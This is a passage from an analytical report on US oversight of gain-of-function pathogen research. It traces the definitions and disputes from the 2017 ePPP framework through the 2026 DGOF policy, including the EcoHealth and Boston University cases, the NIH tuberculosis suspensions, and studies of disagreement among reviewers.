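The DURC definition, the pause and the framework all used the phrase "reasonably anticipated", but nobody had defined it. When GAO audited the framework in January 2023, it found that HHS had no standard for interpreting the phrase. One expert told GAO that some readers could take it to mean that an ePPP was more likely than not, and others that an ePPP was certain. The framework referred readers to the NSABB's 2016 report for examples, but GAO found that these only repeated the definition.

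Officials at HHS and CDC accepted that the wording was subjective and said more clarity would help, while NIH officials said it was clear enough. But NIH's own institute for infectious diseases, which funds most of this research, had written separate guidance telling its staff to include doubtful cases. GAO reasonably took that as a sign that the staff had needed help.

By September 2022, agencies had referred only three projects to the HHS group in almost five years. All three were on influenza and came from the infectious disease institute. Two had been carried over from the 2014 pause, so only one was new, and NIH funded that one only after the scientists had switched to methods that did not involve an ePPP. By July 2025 the total was four, according to GAO.

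As with the early DURC reviews, the low number doesn't show that dangerous projects are rare, because outsiders never see the projects an agency decides not to refer. HHS also kept the names of its review group's members secret because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO said the secrecy prevented it from judging whether the reviewers had the right expertise.

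GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about its reviews. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and it had not carried out either one by December 2025.

### EcoHealth Alliance and the starting virus

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, had an NIH grant to study the risk that SARS-like coronaviruses would spread from bats to people. Part of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so the grant became central to the public argument about the origin of COVID-19. People can determine whether the project fell under the ePPP framework without knowing where the pandemic began.

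NIH gave GAO two reasons for excluding the project. Nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect humans, so NIH did not consider them potential pandemic pathogens. NIH also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans.

Critics, including Ebright and Senator Rand Paul, replied that this was gain-of-function research and should have had the extra review. The researchers had gone beyond collecting samples and built chimeras, which are viruses that combine genetic material from different viruses. The critics held that the experiment's result is what matters, however harmless the starting virus may be.

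The wording favors the critics on NIH's first reason, because HHS defined an ePPP as the result of enhancing "a pathogen" and did not require that pathogen to be a pandemic threat already. The NSABB's working group had been more explicit, writing that a natural pathogen with only one of the two attributes would count if an experiment was likely to add the other. It also allowed reviewers to use evidence from animals when they had none from people. However, GAO's summary of the framework mentions the enhancement of pathogens that "already" have pandemic potential, so NIH was not alone in considering the starting pathogen.

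NIH's second reason is harder to dismiss. If no one has ever caught a virus, a reviewer has little basis for predicting that an altered version will spread widely from person to person. Scientists had known since 2013 that at least one coronavirus from horseshoe bats could infect human cells, but a virus that infects cells in a dish may be far from able to cause a pandemic. A critic could answer that the reviewer had just as little basis for ruling out wide spread. The framework did not specify whether this uncertainty should count for or against the research.

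After EcoHealth reported that it had built chimeras, NIH added a precaution to the grant. Work on the chimeras had to stop if they grew faster than the parent virus by a set amount. NIH chose growth as the measure because it had no data on how virulent or transmissible the new viruses were. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that mice infected with one chimera had become sicker than mice infected with the parent virus, and called the result unexpected.

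People cited the condition and the result in support of both sides. Critics argued that a funder that sets a limit on growth must already think that growth is possible. A defender would say that sensible people take precautions against things they don't expect, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Both are plausible accounts of a small but real chance, and HHS had never decided whether a small chance counts as "reasonably anticipated".

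The 2014 pause covered harm to any mammal, so the mice's illness could count in its own right. Under the 2017 framework, it was only evidence of how the pathogen might affect people. HHS's definition of "enhanced" did not include the words "in humans", but the department added them on a web page, *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*.

### Boston University and the baseline

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a study of a chimera that combined the original strain of the COVID-19 virus with the later Omicron variant. In a type of mouse especially vulnerable to the virus, the original strain killed all the animals, the chimera killed 80% and Omicron killed none.

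The university said the chimera was less dangerous than the original virus, so the research had not enhanced the virus. Its biosafety committee and the city's health authority had approved the work. Critics compared the chimera with Omicron, the strain then circulating worldwide, and said scientists had made a mild virus deadly to mice. Ebright called the work a clear case of ePPP research. NIH, which had given the laboratory some funding, said it would have liked to know beforehand and began asking whether the project should have gone to HHS for review.

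Both sides accepted the same figures. They disagreed because "enhanced" is a comparison, and HHS had never said what reviewers should compare a new virus with. When a scientist makes one change to a virus, the obvious baseline is the original virus. But a chimera has two parent viruses, and each side could choose the one that suited its case as the baseline.

Corey Meyer of Gryphon had warned the NSABB about this problem six years earlier, in a public comment at its May 2016 meeting. Meyer asked the board to consider excluding experiments that give a laboratory strain traits from a similar natural strain, as long as the result is no more virulent than the natural strain. The baseline would then be the natural strain that supplied the traits. Applied to the Boston case, the same idea would make the most virulent natural relative the baseline, and the chimera would be excluded because the original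 strain killed more mice.

This baseline is appealing because a laboratory that makes nothing worse than what already exists has arguably added little risk, but the danger of a virus also depends on the people who might catch it. By 2022 most people had some immunity to the original strain from infection or vaccination, and Omicron had spread partly because it could evade that immunity. The chimera could also partly evade it. A virus with Omicron's immune evasion and more of the original strain's severity could be worse for the population of 2022 than either parent, even though neither trait was new. The 2017 definition of "enhanced" mentions only transmissibility and virulence, so it gave reviewers no direct way to account for immune evasion.

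It is also unclear how well results in these mice predict effects in people. The strain that killed every mouse in the study killed roughly one in a hundred infected people, or fewer, so a ranking of strains in such mice may not hold for humans. A university that cites the mice as evidence that its chimera is safer than the original strain must also accept them as evidence that the chimera is deadlier than Omicron.

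The Select Agent rules, which work from a list, did not cover the Boston chimera, which combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus. In November 2021, CDC had listed chimeras that combined the first SARS virus with the COVID-19 virus, after an institution voluntarily told officials about an experiment it was planning. CDC had not listed the COVID-19 virus itself, because hospitals would then have had to report every positive sample, and the law limited emergency exemptions to 60 days. In June 2023, CDC asked for broader power to grant exemptions, and GAO closed its recommendation on that point.

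### The 2023 proposals and the 2024 policy

The government had asked the NSABB in February 2022 to evaluate both the ePPP framework and the DURC policies. NSABB (2023) concluded that the definition of an ePPP was "too narrow". The board worried mainly about the word "highly", because a virus that is only moderately deadly can do enormous damage if it infects enough people. It proposed including pathogens that were moderately transmissible or moderately virulent if they were likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. It also wanted the rule to cover the enhancement of any pathogen, even if the original could not cause a pandemic, which would have removed NIH's first reason in the EcoHealth case.

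The board also proposed removing some of the exclusions for surveillance and vaccine research, covering more agents under the DURC policies and extending oversight to privately funded work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023). Without those exclusions, reviewers would no longer have to decide whether a project counted as vaccine research, but they would have to review many more routine projects. The word "moderately" is also no more precise than "highly". Seasonal flu spreads easily and kills thousands of people in a bad year, so a cautious reviewer might flag much ordinary flu research.

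Before May 2024, a bird flu project could fall under the DURC policies, the ePPP framework and the Select Agent rules at once, while a project on an unlisted virus might fall under none of them. That month, the White House combined the first two in a single policy with two categories. The first category expanded DURC to cover a much longer list of agents. The second, "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", replaced ePPP and required review at the federal department level.

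The policy settled some old arguments. It applied to an enhanced pathogen whatever pathogen the scientists had started with, as the NSABB had wanted. It counted the disruption of existing immunity as a form of enhancement, which addressed an objection Casagrande had made eight years earlier. It also finally defined "reasonably anticipated". An outcome met the standard if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial" likelihood. They did not need to be confident it would happen, but a technically possible outcome did not count if it was very unlikely.

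Under that definition, an ePPP does not have to be certain, or even more likely than not. But the definition gives no minimum probability, so people who used different thresholds could have continued to disagree about EcoHealth.

The definition of an enhanced pathogen still included no baseline for comparison, although adding immunity to it might have made this matter less in the Boston case. The chimera was deadlier to mice than Omicron and better at evading immunity than the original strain, so a reviewer could have called it enhanced whichever parent they compared it with. But a reviewer who compared each trait with the worst natural example could still have concluded that nothing had been enhanced.

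Reviewers had little chance to see how the new wording would work, because on May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it.

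## Dangerous gain-of-function research: the 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), better known as Executive Order 14292, set aside the 2024 policy. It also directed agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and in other countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 120 days, until early September 2025, to write that policy, but did not release it until July 2026. In the meantime, agencies had only the order's own definition, which was presumably meant to last about four months.

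### The order's definition

The 2025 order defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research on an infectious agent or toxin that makes the agent more harmful or more transmissible. The order covers only work that "could result in significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to useful drugs.

Two weeks later, the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) pointed out that the outcomes resemble the effects that had defined DURC. But the Fink committee had written its list of seven kinds of experiment to trigger a review. A broad list does little harm when a scientist whose work is wrongly flagged only has to fill out a form and go through a committee meeting, but under the order that scientist could lose the grant.

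The two sentences also don't quite match. A reader who used the seven outcomes would include research on drug resistance, but one who started from the opening sentence could leave much of it out, because a bacterium that resists a drug is not necessarily more harmful or more transmissible than before. The order also gave no guidance on how likely the significant societal consequences had to be, and it left out the word "negative", so a literal reading would also count the benefits of a cure for malaria.

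### How NIH chose the projects

Within two days, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research. On June 18, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that it would terminate the foreign projects the order described and suspend all others that met the definition. Scientists with NIH money had until June 30 to search their own work for anything the agency had missed. The order allowed for exceptions, but NIH refused to consider requests for them.

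NIH's leaders and staff disagreed about which projects to suspend. The Office of the Director asked the agency's infectious disease institute for projects that could fall under the definition. The institute's staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they didn't consider really dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, then ordered them to submit the full list. NIH gave this account in a post on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate and said that the final decisions would come later, under the new policy.

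Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, cites a Washington Post report that Memoli overruled agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe. The group also cites a letter to the White House, obtained by *Science*, in which Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

These accounts largely agree on what happened. The dispute was over whether the staff should have assessed the projects at all. The staff had a good case, because NIH's public notice covered projects "meeting the definition", and nobody can tell whether a project meets a definition without assessing it. Memoli could answer that the pause was temporary, and that stopping a few harmless projects for a few months was better than missing a dangerous one, but that argument became weaker as the months went by.

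### Why so many tuberculosis projects

NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, and about half involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards and found that NIH had flagged 12 of them under the clause on drug resistance and evading detection. The group said that most of the projects used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or escapes the immune system, and that others aimed to weaken the bacterium. The group advocates for this research, but its count is consistent with the other reporting.

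The drug resistance clause explains much of this. Resistance is one of the main problems in treating tuberculosis, so many tuberculosis researchers study it. Earlier rules mostly would not have covered their work, because the tuberculosis bacterium was not among the 15 agents in the 2012 policy and is not on the Select Agent list. Scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak, since it spreads slowly and antibiotics can cure the disease.

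However, tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. Treatment Action Group cited this toll and an outbreak that had strained local services in Missouri and Kansas to show how badly the world needs the research. A strict reader of the order could use the same facts to argue that a more resistant strain would have "significant societal consequences".

Some other suspensions are harder to defend on any reading of the order. According to Huxiu, several projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and did not work directly with pathogens. The order's definition begins with research "on an infectious agent or toxin", which seems to exclude them.

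In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology led a protest letter whose signers said they were "alarmed" by the suspensions and argued that the paused research already received a high level of scrutiny. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for stronger biosecurity, had expressed mixed views of the order itself. Its *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some of the measures against misuse but warned that the order threatened research the country needs to prepare for pandemics.

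### The test in the 2026 policy

OSTP's new policy, dated July 20, 2026 and released eight days later, kept the order's seven outcomes almost unchanged. The U.S. Government now defines dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research by two tests, and a project has to meet both. The outcome test asks whether research with a biological agent seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of the following:

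1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. disrupting useful immunity or making a vaccine less effective
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
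7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

Research meets the consequences test if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial damage to at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly and a loss of trade in an important farm product. The damage can also come from information, so a project might meet the test even if its organism never left the laboratory.

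OSTP fixed some of the order's problems. It added the word "negative" and dropped the opening sentence about harm and transmissibility, so drug resistance alone now clearly meets the outcome test. It also widened the rule by defining a "biological agent" as any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage materials or natural resources.

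The outcome test covers so much that excluding harmless research depends mostly on the consequences test. For example, Ralph Baric adapted a MERS virus to infect mice. The 2017 framework would have allowed this work unless the virus threatened people. Under the new policy, the change of host meets the outcome test, and funding would depend on whether a reviewer thought the virus "could" do serious damage to society. The policy sets no minimum probability for that damage.

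The outcome test also sets no baseline for judging whether research is "enhancing" an agent's harmful consequences, so each side in the Boston University case could still choose the parent virus that supported its argument.

### Prohibited research and "potential" DGOF research

The policy has a second category, "potential DGOF research", for projects that "could potentially" produce one of the seven outcomes. The consequences test is the same for both categories. Agencies may not fund DGOF research at all, but they may fund potential DGOF research once the new independent panel has reviewed it to make sure it is not DGOF research.

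A project that does not aim at one of the outcomes is therefore banned if it carries a "substantial risk" of one, and reviewed if there is only a possibility. OSTP defined neither "substantial risk" nor "could potentially". It did define a similar phrase, "has the potential", almost exactly as the 2024 policy had defined "reasonably anticipated". Under this definition, relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial" likelihood and would not think it "highly unlikely".

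A sensible reader would probably apply this definition to "could potentially" and assume that "substantial risk" means something more likely, but how much more is unclear. Suppose that experts agree on a 15% chance that a project will make a virus more transmissible. Many people would call that a substantial risk if the virus could start a pandemic, but few would say the same about a 15% chance of rain. If reviewers let the stakes change what "substantial" means, they will count the possible damage twice, once in each test.

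The outcome test also covers research that "achieves" an outcome, and nobody can apply that part of the test until the result is in. If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be DGOF research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognize and report the result can lead to a ban of up to five years on federal life-science funding. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, objected in a comment carried by Huxiu that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The duty to stop and report is reasonable, but the penalty for failing to *recognize* a result is harsh when experts may disagree about whether it counts as DGOF research.

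The policy is also inconsistent about what happens after the panel approves a project. A scientist who receives money for potential DGOF research must follow a risk mitigation plan, but the policy's list of definitions describes such a plan as "not a plan on how to allow" DGOF or potential DGOF research. This could mean that a project must change until it no longer has the potential to produce a listed outcome, or that it can keep some of that potential if the safeguards are good enough. Agencies could reach different decisions on the same proposal depending on which interpretation they chose.

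### Benefits inside the definition

Under the older policies, reviewers weighed benefits only after deciding that research belonged in the category. A flat ban has no later stage for this, so OSTP made weighing benefits part of the definition. A footnote to the consequences test says that some research will contribute to the development and approval of medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, and that reviewers should weigh this against the possible harm.

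This can exempt useful medical research from the ban. But two reviewers who agree on how dangerous an experiment is can still disagree about whether it is DGOF research, because one expects it to lead to a vaccine and the other doesn't. The experts GAO interviewed were evenly split on such benefits, and a one-sentence footnote seems unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

The footnote is also narrow. It mentions countermeasures but not the surveillance of natural outbreaks or the basic understanding of disease. Both were among the main benefits that flu researchers claimed for the H5N1 papers. A reviewer might count those benefits anyway, or conclude that OSTP left them out on purpose.

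### A worked example

A hypothetical university team studies a common bacterium that causes skin infections, which any of four antibiotics can cure. The team wants to learn how the bacterium becomes resistant to one of the four, so that doctors can spot resistance early. The team expects the work to produce some resistant bacteria in the laboratory.

If resistant strains are rare in hospitals, two careful readers should agree that the project meets the outcome test. The test covers research that "achieves" an outcome, whatever its purpose, so it applies even if the team is seeking knowledge rather than resistance itself. If resistant strains were already common, the readers could argue about whether the team had added anything.

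The readers disagree about the consequences test. The more lenient reader points out that three other antibiotics still work, and can't imagine skin infections overwhelming the hospitals. Because the policy says "could", the stricter reader considers an unlikely sequence of events: a leak, a slow spread through nursing homes, and a resistant strain that later becomes resistant to the other drugs too.

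They also disagree about the footnote. The stricter reader thinks an early warning for doctors doesn't count because it is not a medical countermeasure. The lenient reader thinks designing new antibiotics requires knowing how bacteria resist the current ones.

The disagreement matters because the project's outcome is nearly certain, which leaves no middle category for it. If the stricter reader is right about the consequences, the project is DGOF research and no agency may fund it. If the lenient reader is right, the project falls outside both categories and doesn't need the panel's review.

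In a slightly different project, the team studies how the bacterium builds its cell wall, and experts see a 5% chance that some of the altered bacteria will resist an antibiotic. The project needs a review if 5% counts as "non-trivial" and the consequences could be serious, but the team can go ahead if 5% counts as "highly unlikely". Few people would call 5% a substantial risk here, so a ban is improbable, even though the bacteria that worry the stricter reader would be much the same in both projects.

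An unsure scientist will probably declare the project as potential DGOF research and let the panel decide, which takes months. A scientist who fails to declare it could lose years of funding, so the penalties encourage scientists to declare too much or to study something else.

### The exemption for computer work

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. A team could therefore use federal money to design an altered virus on a computer, but would need to check the project against the DGOF definition before proposing to make the virus.

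The exemption makes sense for preventing accidents, since a computer file can't infect a technician. It is less convincing for deliberate misuse, because the policy acknowledges that information can cause significant negative consequences, and a detailed design might be that kind of information. OSTP left the problem to an interagency group that will monitor developments in biology and AI. As a result of the exemption, the federal definition gives companies that build AI filters the least guidance on the kind of material their models produce.

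### Why the government gave up lists

OSTP describes the policy as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach", without giving reasons. One obvious reason is that the earlier lists had gaps, such as the missing coronaviruses. Risk criteria can also cover organisms that don't exist yet. The policy also bans creating mirror organisms, engineered microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which could in theory threaten every living thing on Earth. Some scientists think it is too early for such a ban. OSTP included mirror organisms by naming them in a footnote, so the policy still relies partly on listing.

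The government's other main argument is that funding agencies should not judge their own projects. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that they would no longer be able to grade their own work. Critics had long complained that earlier policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments, according to Reason (2025). Under the 2017 framework, agencies had sent only a handful of projects for departmental review. Independent review should help with this. It matters more under a risk-based rule, which depends on judgment and so gives an agency more room to talk itself into approving a project.

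The policy also covers more privately funded work than its predecessors did. A university that receives federal life-science money must check all its life-science research and report each year on any DGOF or potential DGOF research funded by someone else. OSTP acknowledges that the government would need new legislation to stop all such research.

### The reception

The Department of Health and Human Services praised the policy, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. But some people who had wanted stricter rules were uneasy. Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had found the 2017 framework too weak. He said agencies might apply the new policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), an excerpt from the report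 in *Science*.

The text easily allows both very strict and very permissive readings. A strict agency could ban the study of skin infections. A permissive one could fund a bird flu experiment that it agreed was meant to make the virus more transmissible, by deciding that a hoped-for vaccine outweighed the danger.

Gronvall was harsher, telling *Science* she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases. The text only partly supports that. It explicitly permits the development of essential medical products, and the added words "substantial risk" and "negative" would make little sense in a document meant to stop all such research. But a policy can discourage research without being intended to, and the tuberculosis suspensions gave scientists a reason to expect a broad reading. Gronvall and Lipsitch both feared that uncertainty would delay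 research that carries almost no risk of causing disease.

Allen Segal, the chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, saw the policy as a step toward bringing other countries up to American safety standards. He told CIDRAP that at home, the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to "detect, prevent, and treat illness". He also found the instructions for weighing risks against benefits too broad and possibly confusing. Better facilities would reduce accidents but do little to prevent the misuse of published results.

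### Waiting for the guidance

Agencies could clear up much of this vagueness when they explain how they will apply the policy. Counting from the policy's date, they had until October 18, 2026 to set up the panel and until November 17 to issue guidance to research institutions. The report in *Science* gives October 26 for the panel, apparently counting from the policy's release. By early December, no announcement of the panel or the guidance seems to have been widely reported, although an agency may have published something without much notice.

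The delay matters most to the scientists whose work NIH stopped in 2025. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued with the policy, their projects stay paused until both the guidance and the panel are in place. Until then, the panel cannot consider whether the tuberculosis studies that NIH's own staff had tried to take off the list were dangerous.

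## How far trained reviewers agree, and why they differ

Because the 2026 definition leaves so much to judgment, the federal panel's decisions will depend partly on who sits on it. Researchers have rarely measured how much qualified people differ when they judge the same project. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) is probably the most detailed attempt. In that study, experienced reviewers and students assessed real projects using a form based on the US government's guide to DURC.

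### Four student projects

The projects came from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams, mostly undergraduates, spend a summer engineering organisms. Between July and November 2021, 18 experienced reviewers and 49 recent competitors each read packets of four to eight pages on up to four past projects. Using a form, they worked through the official definition of DURC, answered questions about possible harms and benefits, and then rated each project's overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Each project received 8 to 11 expert ratings.

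| Project | Intended benefit | Worry | Experts who would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects that carry a protective virus to crops | Fewer bacterial crop diseases | Someone could spread a harmful virus the same way | 2 of 8 |
| Proteins with building blocks that natural proteins lack | New kinds of protein | New toxins | None |
| A fungus that kills cockroaches | Pest control | Someone could apply the methods to other pathogens | None |
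| Bacteria that make psilocybin, a hallucinogen | Cheaper research on mental illness | Theft, crime and harm to users | 1 of 8 |

For two of the projects, the experts used four of the five possible ratings, so one reviewer could think a project fairly safe while another, with the same packet, thought it seriously risky. Greene and colleagues had expected the experts to agree more than the students did, because experts share more background knowledge. They found no evidence of this, although the samples were too small to detect a modest difference.

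Students gave higher ratings than experts on average (2.93 against 2.32). The gap was widest for the psilocybin project, which students rated 3.50 and experts 1.80. The students may have counted illegal drugs as a dual-use problem while the experts did not.

The experts were least worried about the cockroach fungus, with an average rating of 1.60. But iGEM's organizers regard that project as a near miss, and in 2019 they added rules on gain-of-function projects. The packets left out the organizers' opinion. The organizers may have overreacted, the experts may have missed something, or the team's failure to consider misuse may have troubled the organizers more than the fungus did. The study can't show which, because nobody knows the true risk of any of the four projects.

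Before they read any packets, the participants also used the government's definition to estimate how much of today's synthetic biology has the potential to be DURC. The 17 experts who answered gave figures from 3% to 100%, with an average of 46%. The students' average was almost the same, but their answers varied less. Some of this range probably comes from the word "potential", which an expert who answered 100% may have taken very broadly. Greene and colleagues think the large majority of projects have little or no such potential.

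### What to do about a project

The form offered eight possible responses, from extra training for the team to stopping the project. Two experts chosen at random agreed on about 60% of them. Two people tossing a coin over each response would agree on half, on average. Agreement was 81% on whether to modify or stop a project, mainly because most experts wanted to do neither, and 53% on the six milder responses.

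Even if people had agreed on a project's risk, they would still have disagreed about how to respond. Those who rated a project as riskier tended to want more precautions, but the correlation was 0.49, so the risk rating accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how many precautions they chose.

A real review committee has at least five members, so Greene and colleagues calculated how often a committee of five would include nobody who wanted to stop a project. If a quarter of all experts would stop the insect project, there is a 24% chance that none of five experts picked at random would want to stop it. For the psilocybin project, the figure is 51%. The same arithmetic gives about a 10% chance that at least three of the five would want to stop the insect project. One university's committee could therefore approve it unanimously while another's had a majority against it. These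 figures are based on the opinions of only eight people, so the true share of experts who would stop the insect project could easily be 10% or 50%.

The study probably overstates how much reviewers disagree about ordinary research. After a pilot survey, Greene and colleagues chose four projects that raised some concern and seemed likely to divide opinion. The competition bans work that needs high containment, so the set included nothing plainly dangerous. None of the projects involved an agent or effect on the official lists, and US policy would not have required a review of any of them. The participants worked alone and could not question the teams, and several complained that they had too little information. All the experts came from the United States, Canada or Europe.

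Still, doubtful cases are a fair test, because committees exist mainly to decide them. Experts also disagree about finished work on dangerous organisms. For example, the three biodefense professionals split on 7 of 22 virus papers.

### Uneven practice across institutions

Whether a project gets reviewed depends on where the scientist works. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2024 survey of 520 people in the United States, mostly biosafety and biosecurity staff. Among academic respondents, 52% said their institution's DURC reviews included some experiments that the official policy didn't cover. Among commercial respondents it was 28%, though only 25 of them answered the question. Only 20% of respondents from one-person safety teams reported such reviews, compared with more than half of those from teams of four or more. The four iGEM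 projects would probably have gone to a review committee at some of these institutions and received no review at others.

The survey also casts doubt on the official count of ePPPs. Sixty-three respondents said their workplace did research that might generate one, and another 44 didn't know, but federal agencies had sent only four projects for departmental review by July 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, because several respondents may share an employer, some of the research may have had no federal money, and "might generate" is looser than the official test. Even so, the people who run safety offices seem to have read the category more broadly than the agencies did.

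Few of these offices have much money for the work. On a scale of 1 to 5, academic respondents rated financial support at 2.13 for DURC oversight and 1.83 for ePPP oversight, compared with 2.87 for the Select Agent rules, which are legally binding. About 70% of respondents spent at least three-quarters of their time on biosafety, and only about 7% spent that much on biosecurity. People whose main job is preventing accidents therefore do much of the work of judging whether research could be deliberately misused.

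Federal agencies also differ in how they treat risky pathogen research. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which pays for vaccine and drug development, told GAO that it does not fund gain-of-function research on pathogens. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it had never turned down a pathogen project because of the risks. NIH, which supported 200 to 300 projects a year on the agents covered by the DURC policies, considered projects case by case.

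### Five questions in one verdict

A reviewer who calls a project too dangerous has answered at least five questions: what the experiment will produce, how likely it is that the product will escape or that someone will misuse the results, how bad that would be, what good the research would do, and how much risk is acceptable. Two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts because they disagree on only one of these questions, and a single rating doesn't show which one.

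Moderate differences on the first three questions also multiply. To use invented numbers, suppose one reviewer estimates a 10% chance that an experiment will produce a dangerous virus, a 1% chance that such a virus would escape, and 10,000 deaths if it did. A more worried colleague estimates 30%, 3% and 30,000. Multiplying each reviewer's estimates gives an average of 10 deaths for the first and 270 for the second, so threefold differences on each question produce a 27-fold difference in estimated risk.

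**Reviewers disagree about what the experiment will produce.** Results from similar work can narrow this disagreement. Doing the experiment normally settles it, but by then it is too late for the review to prevent anything. Reviewers can still disagree about finished results, as they did in the 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's bird flu paper.

Better records of laboratory accidents would help reviewers estimate the chance of an escape. Misuse is much harder to estimate, because attacks are rare and much of what governments know about the people who might attempt one is secret. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that analyzing the security risks of research first requires estimating how likely bioweapons are to threaten the country and how far legitimate research is at risk of misuse. It called such an assessment "fraught with uncertainty".

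In a forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) put the chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 1%, and experts on biological risk put it at 0.85%, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The two groups were closest on this question, perhaps because both could study centuries of natural epidemics. On other biological risks, the experts generally gave higher figures than the superforecasters.

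Models of past outbreaks can narrow the range of estimates for how bad an outbreak would be. But its severity also depends on how quickly a government would respond and whether people would cooperate, which virologists have no special ability to predict.

Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed agreed that research that makes pathogens more dangerous had advanced scientific knowledge, although one called the advances only incremental. The eight split evenly over whether it had helped develop vaccines and treatments, partly because they disagreed about what should count as helping. Some of the publications GAO reviewed credit any study that adds to the knowledge behind a later vaccine, while others credit only studies the developers used directly. Two people who know a vaccine's complete history could therefore still disagree about whether a study contributed to it.

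The rest of the dispute is factual. One expert told GAO that developers respond to threats found in nature and, like the bird flu dissenters, doubted that mutations identified in a laboratory will appear outside it. Researchers could check such predictions against the strains that later emerge, though this might take decades. The literature so far is mostly argument, with seven commentaries and two research articles among the 11 journal articles and similar sources that GAO found relevant.

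Agencies also mean different things by "benefit." ASPR's reviewers ask whether an experiment is likely to move a candidate vaccine or drug toward approval, while FDA managers ask how the research would serve the agency's mission. A basic study of how flu spreads would do badly on ASPR's test, even if it taught virologists a lot.

**Reviewers differ on how much risk is acceptable.** No evidence can settle this. Even if both reviewers in the example accepted the figure of 10 deaths, one could still think the research worth the risk and the other could reject it. Some people also object more to a tiny chance of a million deaths than to a near certainty of one, even when the average number of deaths is the same. For *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, Watson, Watson and colleagues (2017) questioned American specialists about laboratory research for biodefense.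 They concluded that the field needed more discussion of what would be a "red line", meaning research that nobody should do.

US policymakers have long asked reviewers to combine all these answers without explaining how. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, called the weighing of risks and benefits probably the most complicated part of applying the DURC policy, and noted that it had received little attention.

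### Who pays for a mistake

The people who judge research also stand to lose different things. A scientist whose project is stopped may lose a grant and years of work, while most of the victims of an outbreak would be strangers. A security official can expect blame for an attack that used a published paper, but not for a vaccine that was never invented. A funding agency has already put money and reputation into the research it chose. According to Rappert, the director of NIH's infectious disease institute reportedly said that in recent decades no NIH research had turned out to have been improperly funded or published. That may be true, but he had a stake in the claim because his institute had distributed much of the money.

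Greene and colleagues' results are only partly consistent with self-interest. The students were the ones doing the experiments, and 29% of them thought synthetic biologists were too cautious, while none of the experts did. But the students also rated the projects as riskier than the experts did and wanted more precautions. One possible reason is that the experts knew better how much delay and expense precautions cause. Participants who were excited about a project also did not rate it as less risky. However, none of the participants had money or a career at stake, so the results offer little reassurance about investigators who have to judge the danger of their own grant applications.

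The public bears much of the risk but usually has no seat on the committee. Greene and colleagues argue that decisions should reflect how much risk the public is willing to accept, since a serious accident or attack could affect people far from the laboratory. If committees apply different standards to similar projects, they can't all be matching what the public would accept, but their disagreement doesn't show whether the strict or the lenient committees are further from it.

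### Whether discussion helps

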